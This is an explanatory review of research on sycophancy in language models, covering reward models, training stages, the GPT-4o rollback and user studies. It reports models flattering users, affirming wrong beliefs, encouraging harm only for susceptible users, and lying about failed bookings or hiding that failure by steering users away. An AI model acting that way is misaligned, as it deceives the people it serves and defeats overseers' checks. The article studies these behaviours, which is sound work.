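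DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, kept its first-ranked answer on top only 60 per cent of the time when the user confirmed that answer, which should have changed nothing. Many of its original correct rankings were probably lucky guesses that any change to the prompt would upset, so its 63 per cent reflects instability as well as agreement with the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case because it followed almost every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones, as one would expect if the user's opinion counted heavily in its scores.

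The differences between models also qualify the finding by Shapira and colleagues that their three reward models behaved alike. The three Skywork models were trained by the same process from different language models, and their rates with wrong suggestions range from 24 to 43 per cent. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore matter a good deal.

Some deference to the user may be reasonable, because a suggested answer is evidence if most people who suggest one are right. Filtering out questions that a reward model got wrong without a suggestion weakens this defence, but a model can rank the right answer first without being sure of it. One-sentence replies are unlike what a chat model writes, and they leave no room for the explanations that helped corrections in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Fein and colleagues did not train chat models against these rewards, so their rates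 describe the scores that training would use, not how sycophantic the resulting models would become.

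## The training stages at which sycophancy appears

In the small open models where researchers have been able to check, preference training usually doesn't make a model much more sycophantic. Most of the sycophancy is already present after SFT, and some of it in the base model. This is evidence against the common view that preference training is the main cause. That view is plausible, since raters slightly favour agreement and optimisation can enlarge a small bias in the reward, but if it were right, sycophancy should increase a lot during preference training. Raters may still be partly responsible, because models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers for SFT.

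### Early evidence from Anthropic's models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., Anthropic, 2022) measured sycophancy in models of several sizes that had gone through different amounts of RLHF. In the test, a user describes their background and views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research that has two possible answers. The score is how often the model picks the answer that fits the user's views.

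The clearest pattern in the resulting graph is that larger models agree with the user more, with or without RLHF, though many readers took the graph as evidence that RLHF makes models sycophantic. At the largest size, the base model was less sycophantic than the versions with RLHF, but sycophancy did not rise steadily with more RLHF steps. In the 22-billion-parameter models, it if anything fell as RLHF went on. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) conclude from the result that large base models already agreed with the user and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it.

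A base model can agree with a user without having learned to please anyone, because it predicts text, and text written from one political viewpoint usually continues from the same viewpoint. If a user introduces themselves as a conservative, a conservative answer is a good prediction. Other early results were mixed. According to Yao and colleagues, one group found the same agreement in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's base models.

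Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of optimisation more directly with the reward model from Claude 2's training. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from an earlier Claude model, then used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32, a method called best-of-N sampling. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often as training went on, and its feedback on arguments came to depend more on whether the user claimed to like them. The results for repeated mistakes may have differed because the starting models and prompts did.

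The reward model nevertheless favoured sycophantic answers more often than it needed to. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored, its picks became consistently less sycophantic. They also told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's pick was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time, against about 25 per cent for a judge that always prefers the truth. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pre-training and SFT had probably contributed too.

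### Three open models, stage by stage

To compare stages properly, researchers need a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each one. Yang and colleagues used OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion), whose developers have released these checkpoints and their training recipes. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO for preference training, and SmolLM3 uses a related method. The first two then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is meant to reward answers that a program can check.

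The researchers gave every checkpoint three tests, with language models as judges:

- *Factual rebuttals*, from a benchmark called SycEval, measure how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The user's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to claims of authority, arguments and citations.
- *Opinions* come from the test by Perez and colleagues. A score of 50 per cent is neutral, because it means the model sides with the user as often as against them.
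- *Social sycophancy* comes from *ELEPHANT* and averages four measures of how often a model validates the user's feelings, gives only indirect advice or accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
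| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT score is at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points, and three of them were for OLMo 3. The average change over all nine rows was only 0.3 points.

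The earlier stages changed sycophancy much more, though not always in the same direction. Between the base and SFT checkpoints, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points and agreement with opinions by 8 to 20. Most of the rise in social sycophancy came from emotional validation and indirect advice, because the base models already tended to accept the user's framing. Yielding to factual rebuttals fell overall between the same checkpoints, but in SmolLM3 it fell and then rose sharply. "Mid-training", an extra round of pre-training on selected data, cut that model's rate to 24.5 per cent, and SFT then raised it to 53.4.

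The 92 per cent figure somewhat understates how much agreement rose after SFT, because it is measured from zero. A model with no tendency to agree would score 50 on the opinion test. Measured from 50, Tülu 3 had 83 per cent of its later excess agreement by the end of SFT, while OLMo 3 had only 68 per cent of its final excess.

However, most of OLMo 3's increase after SFT came from RLVR, not preference training. DPO raised its opinion score by 2.2 points to 81.8, and RLVR then raised it to 93.5. It is unclear why training on checkable answers would make a model echo its users' politics, and in Tülu 3 the same kind of training added only 1.5 points. Someone who compared only OLMo 3's SFT and final versions could easily attribute the whole 13.9-point rise to preference training.

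### Looking for the source in the training data

Yang and colleagues then looked for the data that might have taught the models to agree. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. For 450 questions from the opinion test, the researchers recorded a model's activations on the answer that agreed with the user and on the answer that didn't. They treated the average difference, which is a direction in the space of activations, as the model's representation of sycophancy.

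To check this interpretation, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations while the models answered 20 new prompts, each expressing a mistaken belief. An LLM judge rated the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average score from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42. It barely changed OLMo 3's score, though subtracting the direction lowered it from 27 to 16.

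Finally, they ran samples of training data through each model and measured how far the activations pointed in this direction. On average, SFT and preference data scored the same in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the training runs used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. The researchers infer that most sycophantic training examples probably appear during SFT.

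The researchers acknowledge that these scores don't establish cause. The top datasets often describe named characters and contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a cheerful, personal tone. Counting examples is also a poor way to compare SFT with DPO, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. For all three models, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. A small set of pairs that consistently differ in this way could have more effect than a large set of mildly sycophantic examples.

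### When preference training does make a difference

Blank and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B and found that DPO had a large effect. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study initially answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different objections. The model gave up its correct answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. With Yang and colleagues' factual rebuttals, DPO had raised the rate by only 3.3 points.

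Differences between the tests probably explain part of this disagreement. The escalating rebuttals already made OLMo 3 abandon 60 per cent of its correct answers after SFT, so they may be too strong to reveal a change that appears under milder pressure. Both groups found that Tülu 3 became somewhat less sycophantic during DPO.

To explain the increase in OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues examined its preference data. Nearly half of the pairs take the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 models. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in when challenged. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that DPO favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Training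 Tülu 3 on Qwen pairs instead of its usual ones made it more than twice as sycophantic as its SFT checkpoint.

Almost none of the original OLMo 3 pairs show a user disputing a fact, so the model did not learn from direct examples. It apparently learned the difference between the two Qwen models from answers on unrelated topics. Ordinary SFT on the same chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which is another reason not to judge the stages by how many examples they use.

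These recipes also limit what we can learn about human raters from the checkpoint comparison. LLM judges or a fixed rule, rather than people, chose the preferred answers in nearly all of the data described for OLMo 3 and in all of Tülu 3's. For these two models, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang and colleagues, therefore mostly tested preferences that didn't come from people.

People's preferences may instead have entered earlier, through the SFT data. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models wrote a sizeable share of the SFT answers, and those models had already been through preference training. If raters' tastes made them more sycophantic, SFT could pass this on to a new model, and the sycophancy would appear in checkpoints from before the new model's own preference training. The researchers could not trace this influence because the frontier models' training recipes are secret.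 Knowing that the behaviour enters at SFT still helps a developer decide which data to clean, even though it doesn't establish where the behaviour first came from.

The models' size and the kind of training they received are also limitations. Commercial developers may optimise harder, or train on their own users' ratings, as OpenAI did for its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### What base models already do

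The base models' answers in these comparisons are hard to interpret, because a model that only continues text may not treat the prompt as a conversation. Yang and colleagues had to filter out many incoherent answers. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each option, so they didn't have to judge free text. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that base models and chat models differ in how they respond to suggestions and objections.

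The suggestion was a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", placed before the question. The model's *lead* is the log-odds of its own answer over B without the suggestion, and the *push* is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With a push of 1, a model that favours its own answer over B by 60 to 40 (a lead of 0.41) will switch, but one that favours it by 90 to 10 (a lead of 2.20) will not, even though the suggestion has moved both equally.

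Every base model shifted towards the suggested option, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, later training did not change which source had the larger effect. But a sentence that merely mentioned an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it, so much of the shift was not deference. Later training also made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the others two to twenty times larger. A chat model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

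The result was different when the user responded to the model's answer by saying they didn't think it was right and asking whether the model was sure. Three of the base models usually kept their answer, though one of them gave way more often when it had been unsure. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model at the same level of certainty, and this was already true after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 each stage made it worse.

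In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, base models abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of their correct answers. The study's rebuttals included arguments and citations, and a change of answer would be a more natural continuation of such text than of a bare expression of doubt. Both studies nonetheless found sycophancy well established by the end of SFT.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute even less sycophancy to pre-training. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, on five pairs of base and chat models. In four pairs, the number of times the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one was less than 5 per cent of the chat model's total. These are counts, so a base model that gets fewer questions right to begin with has fewer chances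 to switch. That may explain part of the gap, but the results are still hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models often follow a suggestion.

The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched about one and a half times as often as its chat version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pre-training data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the reason but could not test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up behavior from another model's preference training through its pre-training data.

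### Fine-tuning for warmth

SFT can also make a model more sycophantic without anyone intending to teach it to agree. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the replies in real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style, then used SFT to train five finished chat models, including GPT-4o, on the new replies. The rewriting instructions, given in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to keep every fact unchanged while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings.

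On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories with nothing added, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. The warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief.

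Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. When they fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies, the change in error rate ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. Shorter answers explained little of the effect.

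The experiment shows that SFT can cause sycophancy even when the training doesn't compare answers. It does not show that warmth and accuracy must conflict, because the answers were rewritten to be validating as well as friendly, and a model that learns to validate feelings might easily validate beliefs too. It also does not measure how SFT affects a base model, since all five models were already chat assistants.

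### Written criteria for LLM judges

Sycophancy can also enter through the instructions given to an LLM judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values that chat models express in real conversations, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They selected 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, then asked Claude to write grading criteria for each. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but Claude still wrote some criteria that favoured it. For social harmony, it wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

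For each value, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that emphasised the value and the other with a judge that emphasised its opposite. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the method reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88 per cent of test cases, against 36.93 per cent for those trained to express the opposites. This gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10, as one would expect if optimisation was enlarging a bias in the reward. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

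A neutral judge led to a sycophancy rate of 37.89 per cent, and emphasising the values added only about 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried 20 values picked at random, which raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. Asking a judge to reward kindness therefore won't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, but the exact wording of the criteria is worth checking before training.

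## Training and tailoring on users' own approval

Commercial developers can collect feedback from the people who use their products, a source that the small open models mostly lack. A paid annotator usually follows instructions and judges answers to someone else's question, whereas a user who clicks thumbs up judges an answer to their own question, often about their own conduct, and records only whether they liked it at that moment. If someone asks whether they were right to walk out on a friend, they may well approve of a yes, and that approval stays in the data even if they regret it a month later.

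*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives two more reasons why users' feedback is riskier to train on than annotators' ratings. First, a user's messages reveal a lot about the person who will rate the response, so training can teach the model to treat different people differently. A model normally has no such information about an annotator, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. Second, users can't always see what the model did. If a flight booking fails in the background and the model claims it succeeded, the user has good reason to click thumbs up. Developers are still interested in these clicks because they cost nothing and show whether customers like the product.

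### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then running in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had realised that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

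The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI trains on several weighted rewards at once, and it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a change of weights might do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the reward from clicks scores it 1.5 points above. If the primary reward has 80 per cent of the weight and clicks have the rest, the flattering answer scores half a point lower overall. If the weight is split equally, it scores a quarter of a point higher, and strong optimisation could then make the model flatter users regularly.

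OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. They therefore measure much the same liking that the new reward encouraged, and were unlikely to expose its faults. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

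The causal claims are OpenAI's own, and it hedges them. In the first post, it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, published days later, its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed, and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post gives measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, or results from training the model without the new reward. The second post does describe the company's procedures in unusual detail. The programmer Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) welcomed the second as much more in-depth and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Because several things changed at once, outsiders still can't tell how much of the flattery came from user feedback.

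OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues had already studied this kind of training under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model that at first behaved well almost everywhere. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, such as with a thumbs up or down, so it does not need pairs of answers to compare.

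They tried four situations:

- *Therapy.* A user wants to do something harmful, such as give in to a craving for drugs, and approves of encouragement. The model learned to encourage it.
- *Booking.* The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- *Advice.* A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. Those who go ahead enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
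- *Politics.* The user's question reveals their opinion. The model often agreed from the start, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore mixed in a second kind of user. Background text in the prompt suggested that some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. Only the first kind rewarded encouragement to do harm. Even when they made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harm when talking to them and to give everyone else sound advice. The result did not depend on the text calling them gullible.

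The exact solution of the training objective reweights the answers to each prompt separately, which may explain why such a small group can be enough. If something in the prompt identifies a susceptible user, the same answer earns the most reward whether such users are 2 per cent of the population or all of it. Their rarity only means that the model has fewer examples to learn from.

The problem is harder to detect when few users are susceptible. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a test of toxic language, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, any difference disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy answers. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped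 more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

The researchers also took a model trained with users of whom 10 per cent were susceptible, and asked it to write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but they caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

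The experiment had no real users, and the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble. They concede that the advice scenario in particular is unrealistic. The results show what this training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, but they don't show how many people rate answers that way.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), but first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human answer, either a popular Reddit reply or one from a professional columnist. An LLM judge marked whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly did not endorse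 it, or did neither.

The article's best-known figure, that models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, is a difference in percentage points. The underlying counts are in the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). People endorsed the user in 39 per cent of the answers that took a side, and the models did so in 87 per cent on average, which is more than twice as often and a gap of 48 points. (The article gives both 48 and 49.)

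However, these percentages exclude most answers, because most took no explicit side. The table uses the preprint's counts to show shares of all answers, averaged across the 11 models.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly did not endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Took no explicit side | 68% | 72% |

Counted this way, the gap in endorsement between models and people is 13 points, and the models differ from people at least as much in how rarely they tell users they are wrong. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorsed users no more than people did.

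The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases, but they were asked for a one-word verdict, and tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent. A better test for a bias towards the user is to present the same conflict from both sides. According to *When the market asks no price*, a theoretical article about chatbot use, the models in *ELEPHANT* affirmed both sides in 48 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from independent coin tosses.

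Finally, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. When the models took a side, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. This test had no human comparison.

### How approval affects people in a conflict

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States tested how such answers affect the people who receive them. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one conflict, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read a reply saying they were in the right or in the wrong.

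In the third experiment, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the model to regard the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and unjustified. They told both to stay polite and empathic.

Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

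| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Approval had a clear but smaller effect when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of these messages after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after approval.

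In the first experiment, some replies had a warm tone and others a neutral one, but tone did not change how much approval affected people's judgment of the conflict. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the replies labelled as human more, but were swayed no more by them than by those labelled as AI. Telling people that advice comes from an AI may therefore offer little protection.

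People nonetheless preferred the approving model. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. Some described it as objective or fair. In the preprint, about 7 per cent of participants mentioned objectivity after chatting with the approving model and 8 per cent after chatting with the disapproving one, so participants seem not to have noticed that the approving model was simply taking their side.

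The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared flattery with a model that found the user at fault whatever they had done, which isn't good advice either. The two groups could differ because approval made people more certain, because disapproval made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design.

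Whether the people in the live chat were worse off is also debatable. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, not what they later did. A letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect on users but says that methodological and interpretive questions remain. It also calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, which the experiments did not test because they involved no model training.

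### What developers gain from flattery

If people rate flattering answers highly and come back for more, a developer has reason to tolerate the flattery. High ratings look like success in tests and can be used in training, and returning users are good for business. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release.

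Their experiments support only part of this argument. Participants preferred approval to condemnation, but the study didn't offer them tactful advice that took both sides seriously. If users like such advice as much as flattery, the commercial pressure to flatter is weaker than it seems. Also, the 13 per cent increase is in people's stated willingness to return, not in how often they returned.

Some evidence about longer use comes from a more extreme setting. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, reports that Moore and colleagues found that chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions correlated with longer conversations. Endorsement may keep people talking, but people with strong delusions may also talk longer and give a chatbot more to endorse.

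The GPT-4o update suggests that the incentive to flatter users has limits. The flattering version did well in small-scale tests, which helped persuade OpenAI to release it, but the company withdrew it after the full release drew a public backlash. Users might not react the same way to milder flattery that they take for fair advice.

### Profiles and memory

A chat service can make a model more sycophantic without further training. Many services store facts about a user, or parts of earlier conversations, and add them to the prompt, which gives the model more clues about what that user would like to hear.

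To measure the effect, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented users, each designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. They gave these messages to 14 models and varied only the text that came before them. Placing a profile of the same invented user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This is more than twice the effect of the judges' criteria in their training experiment, though that experiment used a single small model.

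A previous conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased inappropriate agreement, even when that person was not the user who wrote the message. A long analytical text slightly reduced such agreement. So neither the length of the prompt nor a match between the profile and the user explains the effect. Personal material of any kind may lead a model to respond as if in a friendly conversation, where people tend to agree.

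These figures come from invented users and messages written to provoke the problem, so they don't show how often a real user with a stored profile receives a sycophantic answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a similar result by Jain and colleagues, who found that models agreed with users more when the prompt included earlier interactions or a memory profile. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

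OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o incident nevertheless included plans for more personalisation, by letting users choose between several default personalities and give feedback during a conversation. Someone who wants blunt answers could use such settings to reduce flattery, but a stored profile can increase it without the user asking.

Memory could also make training on users' clicks more harmful. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model could single out susceptible users because the prompt contained clues about them, and a stored profile can supply similar clues. The researchers suggest that feedback could teach a model to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile, though they did not test this with a real memory feature.

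## Length, formatting and a confident tone

A tidy list or a confident sentence can please almost anyone, whereas a model can tailor flattery only if it knows something about the user. Raters often prefer answers with such features, though their tastes vary with the setting, and some features, such as length, often come with real content. Reward models match people's preference for lists fairly closely. They are less reliable on length and confidence, and can score a wrong answer above a right one because of its length or how confident it sounds.

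### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, which partly justifies a reward model scoring them higher. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from PPO came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human ratings of answers to general questions (the WebGPT dataset), upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site, and machine-generated preferences between replies in a dialogue. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write.

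The researchers isolated the effect of length by sorting answers into narrow bands of similar length and comparing the rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent for the dialogues and 53 per cent for the technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. LLM judges decided these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. But this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer text and won only 48 per cent of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged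 repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully, which would make some of the added length useful.

The raters favoured longer answers much less strongly than the reward model did. Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7 per cent of the human choices in WebGPT, yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair to see why. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs, and where it became high, raters had mostly preferred the longer answer. Most of its confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher. Length is probably easier to learn than people's many other reasons for a choice, so a slight imbalance towards longer answers in the data can dominate the scores.

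Newer reward models behave differently. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where extra words need not change whether an answer is correct. They paired each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordy rewrite of that correct answer. The wrong answers and the original correct answers each averaged under 200 words, while the rewrites averaged 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

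| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct answer when that was the longer one. The other four did worse when the correct answer was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Marking an answer down for padding is reasonable, but a padded correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

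The penalty in the table may apply mainly to heavy padding, since the newer reward models seem to have only a slight length bias in ordinary use. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, all five models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may attract both long answers and high scores. Preference training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended prompts, the correlation between length and score within a prompt was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the others. Singhal and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.72, though with different prompts and answers.

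### Lists, bold type and emoji

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that people like lists about as much as reward models do. A language model rewrote answers to add one feature, such as list formatting, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, reduces the influence of other changes that rewriting makes. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the two versions. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

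The reward models chose the list 89.5 per cent of the time, close to the human result, and disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15 per cent of pairs. In a sample of their training data, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5 per cent of the time. The rise from 65.5 to 89.5 per cent does not by itself show that the models amplified a preference in the data, because answers there also differ in content, which can outweigh formatting, whereas the two rewrites differed in little besides formatting. The prompts were also single-sentence questions, and a list may suit many of them well.

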